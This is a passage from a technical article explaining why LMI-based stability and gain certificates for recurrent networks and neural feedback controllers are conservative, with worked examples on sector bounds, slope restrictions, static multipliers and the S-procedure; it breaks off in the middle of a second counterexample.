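# Why certified stability bounds for neural dynamical models are conservative: sector bounds, slope restrictions and static multipliers

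## Neural dynamical models, and what it means to certify one

A neural dynamical model is a system that evolves in time and contains a neural network in its update rule or its feedback loop. Recurrent neural networks are the classic case. They carry a hidden state from one time step to the next, and engineers use them to predict how a machine or a chemical process will respond to its inputs. The other common case is a trained network that controls a physical system, such as a pendulum or a car, using feedback from the system's motion. People who rely on either kind of model want to know whether it always returns to rest after a disturbance and how much it can amplify one. A certificate is a solution to a mathematical condition that proves such a property for every trajectory. It often includes a numerical bound, for instance that the output is never more than 14 times as large as the disturbance.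 The bound can be correct and still be much larger than any amplification the model actually produces.

### One form for both kinds of model

A neural network alternates between linear steps, which multiply by weights and add, and an activation function φ, a fixed curve such as tanh or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, v), which acts on each neuron separately. Control engineers put all the linear steps on one side and all the activations on the other:

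x(k+1) = A x(k) + B w(k) + input

v(k) = C x(k) + D w(k) + input

w(k) = φ(v(k))

Here x(k) is the state at step k, v(k) and w(k) are the vectors of values entering and leaving the neurons, and A, B, C and D are fixed matrices. "Input" stands for outside signals and constant biases. This is the Lur'e form, a linear dynamical system in feedback with the activation functions.

Take a recurrent network with two tanh neurons and an outside signal d:

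h₁(k+1) = tanh(0.5 h₁(k) − 0.8 h₂(k) + d(k))

h₂(k+1) = tanh(0.8 h₁(k) + 0.5 h₂(k))

The two bracketed expressions make up v, the two tanh values make up w, and the next state equals w. So A and D are zero, B is the identity matrix, and C holds the four weights.

Now suppose two neurons control a tank's temperature in a feedback loop. Let x be the temperature's deviation from its target. Without correction or disturbance, x shrinks by a tenth at each step. The controller adds a correction u and the surroundings add a disturbance d, so x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k) + d(k). The controller is a network with two layers of one neuron each, where w₁ = tanh(2x), w₂ = tanh(w₁) and u = −0.5 w₂. In the Lur'e form, A is 0.9, B feeds −0.5 w₂ into the state, and C passes 2x to the first neuron. D has one non-zero entry, a 1, which carries the first neuron's output to the second. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020),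 in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, do the same for a controller with any number of layers. They stack the inputs of all its neurons into one vector and the outputs into another, and collect every weight and bias in a single matrix.

When D is non-zero, v appears on both sides of its equation, v = Cx + Dφ(v) + input. The model is well-posed if this equation has exactly one solution for every state and input. Even a single neuron can fail this condition, because w = max(0, 2w − 1) has two solutions, 0 and 1, and w = max(0, 2w + 1) has none. *Implicit Deep Learning* (El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a scalar ReLU equation of this kind and shows why feedforward networks are always well-posed. In a feedforward network, such as the tank controller, each layer depends only on earlier ones, so D is strictly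 triangular and one can compute the neurons in order.

When D contains cycles, one needs a test for well-posedness. In the test used by Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, the model is well-posed if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ positive definite. For a single neuron this reduces to D < 1, which rules out D = 2 from the example above.

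### Stability, gain and incremental gain

An equilibrium is a state that the model stays in when no disturbance acts. It is globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory converges to it and trajectories that start close to it stay close. In the tank loop, the equilibrium is x = 0. Since tanh(tanh(2x)) always lies between 0 and 2x, the correction u opposes the deviation and never exceeds it in size. Without a disturbance, x(k+1) therefore lies between −0.1 x(k) and 0.9 x(k), and the deviation shrinks by at least a tenth at every step.

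Stability can also be only local. If we replace 0.9 with 1.2, the tank drifts away from its target without control. The controller still brings it back from small deviations, but its correction never exceeds about 0.38, so a deviation of more than about 1.9 grows without limit. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the model returns to the target.

Gain measures amplification. Write ‖d‖ for the square root of the sum of d(k)² over all time steps. The gain from the disturbance d to an output e is the smallest γ for which ‖e‖ ≤ γ‖d‖ holds for every disturbance, starting from rest. In the tank loop, with x itself as the output, |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.9 |x(k)| + |d(k)|. Summing over time gives ‖x‖ ≤ 0.9 ‖x‖ + ‖d‖, hence ‖x‖ ≤ 10 ‖d‖, so the gain is at most 10. It is in fact exactly 10, as one can see by pushing the tank with a constant disturbance and waiting for it to settle:

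| Constant disturbance | Deviation after settling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 96 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 996 | 9.96 |

Large disturbances overwhelm the controller, whose correction saturates, and the ratio creeps up towards 10 without reaching it.

Incremental gain is the same ratio for differences between trajectories, the largest distance between two outputs relative to the distance between their inputs. It is the Lipschitz constant of the map from input sequences to output sequences. It can exceed the gain, as a two-neuron model without memory shows. Let the output be e = max(0, d − 1) − max(0, d − 2), where d is the input. The output is zero up to d = 1, rises linearly to 1 at d = 2 and stays there. It is never more than half the input, so the gain is 0.5. Between d = 1 and d = 2, the output changes as fast as the input, so the incremental gain is 1.

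Stability of the origin and convergence of all trajectories to one another are equivalent for linear systems, but not for systems with a neural network in the loop. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, point out that a recurrent network with sigmoid activations keeps its state bounded whatever its weights are, but can still be chaotic, so that nearby trajectories rapidly separate. Contraction rules this out by requiring that any two trajectories that start at a and b and receive the same input stay within Kαᵗ|a − b| of each other after t steps, for some constant K and some α below 1. The effect of the initial state therefore fades over time, which matters to someone who uses a model for prediction, since the true initial state is rarely available.

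### Why the exact worst case is out of reach

A simulation proves that the worst case is at least as bad as the result it produced, but the true worst case may be much worse. In the tank loop, the ratio of ‖x‖ to ‖d‖ never exceeds 1.12 if the disturbance never exceeds 0.1, so an engineer could run a billion simulations in that range without coming near the true gain of 10. Simulating larger disturbances is an easy remedy here, because the difficulty depends only on the disturbance's size. In a model with many inputs and long sequences, the worst disturbance may be one particular pattern among an enormous number, and random sampling is unlikely to find it. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, drew ten million random samples and warn that the resulting estimate can make a network look less sensitive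 than it is.

Computing the exact worst case took only a few lines of algebra for the tank loop, but it is difficult for networks in general, even those without memory. A feedforward network is a neural dynamical model without memory, and its incremental gain is its Lipschitz constant. With ReLU activations, the network is linear on each of many regions, one for every attainable pattern of active and inactive neurons, and the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope on any of them. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

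Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. This means that no known algorithm runs in manageable time on all such networks as they grow, and few computer scientists expect one. Scaman and Virmaux concluded that upper bounds are the more valuable approximation, because they guarantee that the output cannot vary by more than the stated amount.

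Later work shows that approximating the answer does not help in general. For two common ways of measuring distance, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network's description. Limiting the number of inputs does not help much either. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) count on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions for a network with ℓ layers, n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs. They prove, again under a standard assumption, that simply enumerating these regions is essentially the best possible method.

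Approximating the Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be hard even when the network has a single input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) composes n tent-shaped functions, each of which folds the interval from 0 to 1 once more, to obtain 2ⁿ linear pieces from a narrow network with one input and one output. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 for such networks.

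One exception is networks whose output is a convex function of the input, for which Froese and colleagues found a polynomial-time method in one norm. But *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that the problem is still hard in the usual Euclidean norm. All of these hardness theorems concern the worst instances, so exact methods may well work on a particular small network.

Stability over unlimited time is harder still. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proved that global asymptotic stability of a linear system with a ReLU controller is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm terminates with the right answer in every case. The same result was already known for systems of the form x(k+1) = sat(Mx(k)), where M is a matrix and sat cuts every entry off at −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons reproduce sat exactly on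 each entry, since sat(v) = max(0, v + 1) − max(0, v − 1) − 1, so any procedure that decided stability for ReLU controllers would also decide it for these saturated systems. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, notes that the question is undecidable even in three dimensions for continuous, piecewise linear-plus-constant maps.

### Settling for an upper bound

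The remaining option is to prove a bound that may be too large. The standard tool is easiest to explain for a linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k), where we look for a symmetric positive definite matrix P such that AᵀPA − P is negative definite. If such a P exists, the function V(x) = xᵀPx decreases at every step, and the state must go to zero. This condition on P is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive or negative definite.

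LMIs are useful because they are convex. If two matrices P satisfy the inequality, so does their average, and a solver that keeps improving its current guess cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. Standard software solves problems of moderate size quickly and reliably. It can also bound the gain: since γ² enters the inequality linearly, the solver can find the smallest γ² for which a solution exists.

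For a linear system the test is exact, because a suitable P exists if and only if the system is stable. Activation functions are not linear, so the analyst replaces each one with inequalities it satisfies, for example that its graph lies between two straight lines, and adds these to the LMI. The test is then no longer exact: the property still holds if the solver succeeds, but failure is inconclusive, as Korda stresses, because the model may be unstable or may be stable but lack a certificate of the chosen form. One can try a larger family of certificates, but undecidability implies that no formula can give the required size in advance.

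This approach is much older than its use on neural networks. In 1944 the Soviet researchers A. I. Lur'e and V. N. Postnikov studied control systems with one nonlinear component. The problem now named after Lur'e is to determine when such a loop is stable for every nonlinearity whose graph lies between two given lines, a property called absolute stability. Checking only the straight lines in between is not enough, contrary to Aizerman's conjecture, because some loops are stable for every such line but oscillate forever with a suitable curve. The circle criterion and the Popov criterion gave valid conditions that engineers could check on a plot of the linear part's frequency response. In 1968 Willems and Brockett derived inequalities that apply when the same nonlinearity occurs many times, as in a layer of neurons. In 1997 Megretski and Rantzer brought many such conditions together as integral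 quadratic constraints, which are inequalities on sums over time of quadratic expressions in a component's inputs and outputs.

This framework treats a neural network as another feedback loop with a repeated nonlinearity. Yin and colleagues applied it to trained controllers, and Revay and colleagues built the inequalities into the model, so that every network in their class is contracting. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives constraints that use the exact shape of the ReLU and link different time steps.

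Their test case, a small recurrent network with two ReLU neurons, also shows how much the choice of inequalities matters. With a general description of the activations that relates only signals at the same time step, the solver certified a gain of at most 14.22. With the new constraints, which cover up to three earlier steps, it certified a gain of at most 1.136 for the same network. Both bounds are valid, but the first overstates the gain by a factor of more than twelve.

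Any model therefore has three relevant numbers: the certified upper bound, which the solver computes; the true worst case, which is usually unknown; and the largest value found by search, which comes from simulating the most damaging inputs anyone has constructed. The true worst case lies between the other two, and conservatism is the difference between it and the certified bound. A wide gap between the certified bound and the search result is not enough by itself to determine how conservative the bound is, because the search may have missed the worst input.

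All three are available for the tank loop. A search confined to disturbances below 0.1 finds a gain of at most 1.12, while the true gain is 10. The certified bound depends on which facts about the controller the analyst uses. If the analyst uses only the fact that the correction is never larger than the deviation, and not that it always has the opposite sign, the result is |x(k+1)| ≤ 1.9 |x(k)| + |d(k)|, which gives no finite bound and does not even prove stability. Including the sign gives a bound of exactly 10.

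## How a sector or slope bound produces a solvable certificate

For the tank loop, we derived a bound from what we knew about the controller in a few lines of algebra. Nobody can do this by hand for hundreds of neurons, so analysts write what they know about each neuron as a quadratic constraint, an inequality that is quadratic in the neuron's input and output. The function V(x) = xᵀPx is also quadratic, so a solver can combine it with these constraints in a single matrix.

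### Sector and slope inequalities

Let v be a neuron's input and w = φ(v) its output, and suppose that the graph of φ lies between the lines αv and βv, with α ≤ β. Control engineers then say that φ lies in the sector [α, β]. For positive v this means αv ≤ w ≤ βv, so w − αv and βv − w are both non-negative. For negative v the two lines change places and both differences are zero or negative. Their product is non-negative either way:

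(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

Conversely, every pair (v, w) that satisfies this inequality lies between the two lines, so the inequality is equivalent to the sector bound. For the sector [0, 1], it becomes w(v − w) ≥ 0, which means that the output lies between zero and the input. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) defines the sector by this product, and *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) uses it to certify a network that controls a diffusion process from its boundary.

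A slope restriction concerns two points on the graph. Take inputs v₁ and v₂, and write Δv for their difference and Δw for the difference between the outputs. If every chord of the graph has a slope between α and β, the same argument gives the incremental form:

(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0

When φ(0) = 0, setting v₂ = 0 reduces the slope inequality to the sector inequality, so a slope restriction implies a sector bound. The reverse does not hold because a sector bound does not limit the slope, as Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) point out in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*. For example, the function v sin²(v) stays between 0 and v, but its slope takes arbitrarily large values as v grows.

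| Activation | Sector | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(0, v) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| tanh | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Leaky ReLU, max(av, v) with 0 < a < 1 | [a, 1] | [a, 1] |
| Logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) | none, because its value at 0 is 0.5 | [0, 1/4] |

Published lists often give [0, 1] as the range of the sigmoid's slopes, as Fazlyab and colleagues do. This interval is valid but four times as wide as necessary, and the certificate depends directly on its width.

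The incremental form involves only differences, so biases cancel, and a neuron that computes φ(v + b) satisfies the same inequality for every b. Xu and Sivaranjani (2023) use this in *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems* to fit a network to an oscillator. They first train the network without constraints, then change its weights as little as possible until a matrix inequality holds, and then retrain only the biases to recover the fit. Retraining the biases can't invalidate the certificate because they don't appear in the matrix inequality.

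Biases also move the equilibrium away from zero, where a sector bound through the origin is of little use. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, handle this case with the incremental form too, by taking the equilibrium as one of the two points.

### How this differs from upper and lower lines

An activation can also be replaced by a pair of lines, as in CROWN, a neural network verification method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN bounds each activation from above by one line and from below by another on a known interval of inputs. For a ReLU whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line is w = av for some a between 0 and 1. CROWN sets a to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and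 to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the lower line and the ReLU small. It then works backwards from the output, substituting the upper or lower line at each layer according to the sign of the weight in front, until it has a bound on the output that is linear in the network's input. CROWN needs no optimization solver, and Zhang and colleagues used it to bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

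Neither the sector bound nor CROWN's pair of lines is tighter everywhere. For a ReLU with input v between −1 and 1, CROWN bounds the output w above by (v + 1)/2 and below by v. These lines meet at v = 1, so w must equal its true value of 1, while the sector [0, 1] allows any w from 0 to 1. At v = 0, the sector allows only w = 0, while the lines allow any w from 0 to 0.5.

The gap at zero complicates a stability proof, because a model whose neurons may output 0.5 from zero input may not come to rest. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a descendant of CROWN checks that a proposed V decreases on a box of states. The verifier splits the box into smaller boxes, where the lines fit more closely, until every box passes. The condition it checks includes a small tolerance to handle the equilibrium.

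A second difference is that the lines need a bounded interval. Suppose a line sv + b stayed above the ReLU for every v. For large positive v it would need s ≥ 1, and for large negative v it would need s ≤ 0, so there is no such line. The sector inequality escapes this because it is a product: the line that is the upper limit for positive inputs is the lower limit for negative ones. A single quadratic inequality therefore covers all inputs, which is what a proof of global stability needs. (On a limited range of inputs the sector, too, can be made narrower.)

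### Building the stability condition

Take the Lur'e form without outside inputs and with D = 0, so that the next state is x⁺ = Ax + Bw and the neurons' inputs are v = Cx. Let every activation lie in the sector [0, 1]. As for a linear system, assume a storage function V(x) = xᵀPx with P symmetric and positive definite. Over one step it changes by

V(x⁺) − V(x) = (Ax + Bw)ᵀP(Ax + Bw) − xᵀPx

This has to be negative whenever w = φ(Cx). If we forgot about φ and allowed any w at all, the requirement would be hopeless: at x = 0, any w with Bw ≠ 0 makes V rise. The sector inequalities put back part of what we know about w. Each neuron i satisfies wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0. Multiply this by a weight 2λᵢ ≥ 0, add up over the neurons, and collect the weights λᵢ in a diagonal matrix Λ:

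2wᵀΛ(v − w) ≥ 0

Λ is the multiplier. It is static because it relates only signals at the same time step, whereas a dynamic multiplier would also relate signals from different steps. The factor 2 is there only to simplify the matrix below.

Now require that the sum of the two expressions is negative for every x and every w, except when both are zero:

V(x⁺) − V(x) + 2wᵀΛ(v − w) < 0

Substituting v = Cx and sorting the terms by whether they involve x, w or both gives a block matrix:

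| | x | w |
|---|---|---|
| x | AᵀPA − P | AᵀPB + CᵀΛ |
| w | BᵀPA + ΛC | BᵀPB − 2Λ |

The sum is negative for all non-zero (x, w) exactly when this matrix is negative definite. Its entries depend linearly on P and Λ, so the condition is an LMI.

The solver solves for P and the diagonal of Λ. The matrices A, B and C come from the trained model and stay fixed. With n states and m neurons, there are n(n + 1)/2 + m unknowns. The two-neuron network from the previous section has five, and a network with 100 states and 100 neurons has 5,150.

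Suppose the solver finds a solution. A negative definite matrix leaves some room, so there is an ε > 0 for which the sum is at most −ε|x|². Along a real trajectory w = φ(v), so the added term is zero or positive, and V(x⁺) − V(x) alone must be at most −ε|x|². V therefore falls at every step until the state is zero. Adding up all the steps gives

ε(|x(0)|² + |x(1)|² + |x(2)|² + …) ≤ V(x(0))

An infinite sum of squares is finite only if its terms go to zero, so x(k) goes to zero from any starting state. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove stability by the same summation in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, using a multiplier that may also link time steps.

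The added term is never negative on real trajectories, so it makes the condition easier to satisfy only at other pairs (x, w). Where w violates the sector inequalities badly enough, the term is negative and can outweigh an increase in V that no real trajectory would produce. The solver has to pick weights that make the term negative enough at those pairs without making the condition too hard to satisfy at the pairs real trajectories do produce.

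For example, the two-neuron network with state (h₁, h₂) has A = 0, B = I (the identity) and C = W, where W has rows (0.5, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.5). With P = I and Λ = I, the diagonal blocks of the matrix are both −I and the off-diagonal blocks are Wᵀ and W. The matrix is negative definite because W shortens every nonzero vector, multiplying its length by √0.89, about 0.943. So h₁² + h₂² falls by at least 11% per step, whatever the state.

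One can compute such a rate directly with the solver. Calafiore and El Ghaoui replace −P in the top-left block by −ρ²P, with ρ below 1, and obtain V(x(k)) ≤ ρ²ᵏ V(x(0)). For a fixed ρ this is still an LMI, so one can lower ρ until the solver fails. Calafiore and El Ghaoui also note that if the network's weights are unknown as well, the weights multiply P and Λ, and the problem is no longer convex. For linear plants, Junnarkar and colleagues restore convexity to the design problem with a change of variables.

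When the neurons feed one another within a time step, D is not zero and v = Cx + Dw. The bottom-right block becomes BᵀPB − (2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ). Since BᵀPB is positive semidefinite, the block can be negative definite only if 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ is positive definite, which is the test for well-posedness from the previous section. For activations with slopes in [0, 1], a solution of the LMI therefore proves both well-posedness and stability.

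Handling another sector [α, β] only requires replacing 2wᵀΛ(v − w) with the weighted sum of the terms 2(wᵢ − αvᵢ)(βvᵢ − wᵢ). Alternatively, one can convert every sector to [−1, 1], as Junnarkar and colleagues do, by subtracting the sector's middle line from the activation and rescaling the remainder. This turns a ReLU into the absolute value |v|. The rest of the loop absorbs the subtracted line, so the model does not change.

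Starting with [−1, 1] for the original activation, however, discards the fact that the activation never decreases. In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) call guarantees that ignore this fact overly conservative, and show that using monotonicity enlarges the set of weight matrices for which they can prove contraction.

### From stability to gain

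To bound the gain, let a disturbance d enter the state equation, x⁺ = Ax + Bw + Ed, and let e = Fx be the output of interest. V may now rise, since the disturbance can push energy into the model. What must hold instead is

V(x⁺) − V(x) + |e|² − γ²|d|² + 2wᵀΛ(v − w) ≤ 0

for every x, w and d. Along a trajectory the last term is non-negative, so we may drop it. Add up the rest from step 0 to step T. The changes in V cancel in pairs, leaving V at the end minus V at the start. The model starts from rest, where V = 0, and V is never negative, so

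|e(0)|² + … + |e(T)|² ≤ γ²(|d(0)|² + … + |d(T)|²)

Letting T grow gives ‖e‖ ≤ γ‖d‖. Written as a matrix, the condition has a third row and column for d:

| | x | w | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | AᵀPA − P + FᵀF | AᵀPB + CᵀΛ | AᵀPE |
| w | BᵀPA + ΛC | BᵀPB − 2Λ | BᵀPE |
| d | EᵀPA | EᵀPB | EᵀPE − γ²I |

Vahedi Noori and colleagues use a more general version in which the disturbance can also enter the neurons and the output directly. They require the matrix to be strictly negative definite, so that one solution proves both stability and a gain below γ. The solver chooses P and Λ to minimize γ².

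If the same summation starts from a state x instead of from rest, the storage function V(x) is an upper limit on how far the future output energy can exceed γ² times the future disturbance energy.

Other measures of performance can be used in the same place. Calafiore and El Ghaoui, for instance, use a discounted running cost on the state and control effort, and obtain V(x(0)) as an upper bound on the total cost.

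The same LMI also bounds the incremental gain, provided the activations have slopes in [0, 1] and Λ is diagonal. To prove this, we replace x, w, v, d and e with their differences between two trajectories. The linear equations still hold, the incremental inequality replaces the sector inequality, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses this approach for layered networks, stacking the activations of all layers and combining their slope inequality with a dissipation inequality, the kind of energy balance used above. A gain bound from this LMI therefore cannot be smaller than the model's true incremental gain, even if its true gain is much smaller.

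### What the weighted sum can lose

Adding weighted constraints to the inequality one wants to prove is called the S-procedure. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) states it for quadratic functions F₀, F₁, …, Fₘ. To prove that F₀ ≤ 0 wherever F₁, …, Fₘ are all non-negative, it is enough to find weights τᵢ ≥ 0 for which F₀ + τ₁F₁ + … + τₘFₘ ≤ 0 everywhere. In the stability LMI, F₀ is the change in V, each Fᵢ is the sector expression for one neuron, and the weights τᵢ are the λᵢ.

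A certificate needs only this easy direction, as Gokhale and colleagues note about their own certificate. The converse matters when the solver finds no solution. It holds for a single constraint that some point satisfies strictly: if F₀ ≤ 0 wherever F₁ ≥ 0, then a suitable weight exists. So if a model has one neuron and the LMI has no solution, no quadratic V falls for every pair (x, w) in the sector. A proof of stability would then need another kind of storage function or more information about the activation.

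The converse can fail when there are several constraints. According to Fradkov's *Conic S-Procedure And Constrained Dissipativity*, the procedure is in general lossy for quadratic forms in real variables with two or more constraints, and for those in complex variables with three or more.

The tank loop provides an example that can be checked by hand. Treat the controller as one block with output w, so that x⁺ = 0.9x − w, where w lies between 0 and x. With V = x² and λ = 0.9, the expression in the LMI becomes

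(0.9x − w)² − x² + 1.8w(x − w) = −0.19x² − 0.8w²

which proves stability. Now describe the same controller by two facts instead of one: w is never larger than x in size, so x² − w² ≥ 0, and it never has the opposite sign, so xw ≥ 0. Together these allow exactly the same pairs (x, w) as before. Yet no weights work. With V = x² and weights τ₁ and τ₂, the expression is

(0.9x − w)² − x² + τ₁(x² − w²) + τ₂xw

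At w = 0 the expression is negative only if τ₁ is below 0.19, and at x = 0 only if τ₁ is above 1, so no τ₁ satisfies both. Multiplying V by a constant doesn't help, because it rescales both limits by the same factor. The solver would report failure for a plainly stable loop only because we wrote the constraint differently.

This is why analysts choose the form of their inequalities carefully, and why adding an inequality that the others already imply can still improve a bound. Fazlyab and colleagues use this by letting the user include or omit whole families of constraints, trading computing time against conservatism. Common additions are constraints that compare pairs of neurons or that hold only for ReLU.

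The S-procedure is sometimes lossless even with several constraints. *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure* (2026) proves this for any number of constraints if each is a weighted sum of squares of single variables and the function F₀ meets some further conditions. Sector constraints don't have this form as written, because they contain the product vw. Fradkov cites an older result that is closer to the present problem. In 1990, A. Megretski and S. Treil showed that the procedure is lossless for any number of constraints on integrals, over all time, of quadratic expressions in the signals. These constraints only need to hold in total, whereas an activation satisfies its sector inequality at every step, which is a stronger property.

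### An example with no conservatism

Consider a model with one state and one neuron, whose slopes lie in [0, 1] and whose output is zero at zero input:

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.4φ(x) + d

The output is x itself. The solver has to find numbers P > 0 and λ ≥ 0 and the smallest γ for which

P(0.5x + 0.4w + d)² − Px² + x² − γ²d² + 2λw(x − w) ≤ 0

for all x, w and d. The best value is γ = 10, with P = 10 and λ = 4. One can verify this without a solver, because with these numbers the left side equals

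−(56/9)(x − w)² − 90(d − (5x + 4w)/90)²

which is a sum of two squares with minus signs in front, and so never positive. A solver that insists on strict inequality will get as close to 10 as its accuracy allows, since the same P and λ work for every γ above 10.

The worst case occurs when both squares are zero, which happens only if w = x and d = x/10. The first equation describes a linear activation with slope 1. Together, the equations describe a steady state, because 0.5x + 0.4x + 0.1x = x, so the disturbance is constant.

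That case does produce a gain of 10. With φ(x) = x, the model is x⁺ = 0.9x + d, which is the tank without its controller, and a long constant disturbance again brings the ratio arbitrarily close to 10. No valid bound for this class of activations can be below 10, so the certificate's bound of exactly 10 is the smallest possible. At γ = 10, P must also equal 10, because the condition for w = x reduces to (P − 10)² ≤ 0.

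A linear activation is hardly a neural network, but the common activations do just as badly. For a ReLU, a positive disturbance keeps the state positive, where the ReLU has slope 1, so the gain is again 10. A tanh has slope 1 only at the origin, so the disturbance has to be small:

| Constant disturbance | Output after settling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0.01 | 9.999 |
| 0.0101 | 0.1 | 9.87 |
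| 0.195 | 1 | 5.12 |
| 4.6 | 10 | 2.17 |

The disturbance also has to vary slowly. If a small disturbance switches sign at every step, the output settles into an oscillation only about 0.53 times as large as the disturbance. But the gain is the largest ratio over all disturbances, so for tanh it is 10 as well. The certificate replaced the curve by a sector, replaced the sector by one weighted inequality, and restricted V to a quadratic function, and none of these steps loosened the bound.

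The certified bound depends on how well the interval fits the activation. If the same model uses a logistic sigmoid shifted down by 0.5, the activation's slopes lie in [0, 1/4], so the steepest linear model is x⁺ = 0.6x + d, with a gain of 2.5. An LMI with the interval [0, 1/4] certifies a bound of 2.5, and small, slow disturbances produce gains close to this bound. With the interval [0, 1] from the published lists, the LMI would certify 10, which is four times as large.

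The example works out so well because all its coefficients are positive. A steeper activation then always makes the output larger, so the steepest one allowed is the worst case at every state and time. A similar result holds for stability in larger models. Aizerman's conjecture about straight lines fails in general, but *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lure System with Neural Network Feedback* (2025) confirms it for positive systems, in which non-negative states stay non-negative. *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity* (2024) gives a test for neural controllers in continuous time that uses only the two ends of the sector. The matrix for the lower end must have no negative entries off its diagonal, and the matrix for the upper end must be stable. A recurrent network trained without constraints usually has weights of both signs, in which case the theorem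 does not apply.

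## Slack from certifying more functions than the model contains

The stability LMI contains the model's matrices but describes the activations only through the inequalities they satisfy. A solution therefore proves stability for every function that satisfies those inequalities, and the certified gain can never be smaller than the model's gain with the worst-case function. In the one-neuron example above, this added no slack, because a ReLU or a tanh can behave like the worst-case function, the straight line φ(v) = v. In other models, the worst-case function produces behaviour that the real activation cannot, so the bound is too large for the model even if it is exact for the class of functions.

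### A stable loop that every slope-based certificate rejects

Example A has one state and one ReLU:

x⁺ = −0.5x − 1.3 ReLU(x)

The model is x⁺ = −1.8x for positive x and x⁺ = −0.5x for negative x. The state changes sign at every step, so the two factors alternate. Every two steps therefore multiply the state by 0.9, which makes the model stable.

The line φ(v) = v also has slopes in [0, 1], and with it the model becomes x⁺ = −1.8x at every step:

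| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with the ReLU | 1 | −1.8 | 0.9 | −1.62 | 0.81 |
| State with φ(v) = v | 1 | −1.8 | 3.24 | −5.83 | 10.5 |

Any method that tries to prove stability for all slopes in [0, 1] must fail on this model, because the proof would also cover the bottom row, which is not stable. This holds whatever storage function the method uses and however many time steps its multipliers relate.

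*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measures the same effect in a loop with two states and one neuron, whose output is multiplied by a factor α. With φ(v) = v, the loop becomes unstable at α = 1.087. Zames-Falb multipliers, which are dynamic, certify stability up to that same value for every function with slopes in [0, 1], so they leave no slack for the class as a whole. Constraints specific to the ReLU, applied across twelve consecutive steps, certify the loop up to α = 181.5, about 167 times as high. In the paper's simulations at α = 100, the loop returned to rest from all 20 random starting states.

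Knowing that the activation is a ReLU is still not enough to prove Example A stable with a quadratic storage function in one step. For any p > 0, the function V(x) = px² rises from p to 3.24p when the state moves from 1 to −1.8, and this move really happens. What works is a function that weights the two sides differently:

V(x) = 3.5x² for positive x, and V(x) = x² for negative x

From a positive state, V goes from 3.5x² to (1.8x)² = 3.24x². From a negative state, it goes from x² to 3.5(0.5x)² = 0.875x². V falls in both cases, and any other weight between 3.24 and 4 would also work.

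This function equals x² + 2.5 ReLU(x)². *Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems* (Richardson, Turner and Gunn, 2023) uses storage functions of this type for continuous-time models, adding a weighted sum of squared ReLU outputs to xᵀPx. *Strengthened stability analysis of discrete-time Lurie systems involving ReLU neural networks* (Richardson, Turner and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to discrete time, but its LMI replaces the change in the ReLU term with an upper bound based on the slope restriction. When the state of Example A moves from 1 to −1.8, ReLU(x)² falls by 1, but the upper bound allows a rise of about 10. The test therefore fails on Example A, even though the family it searches contains a suitable V.

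### Identical neurons treated as different ones

Example B has two neurons with the same input:

x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.6(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x))

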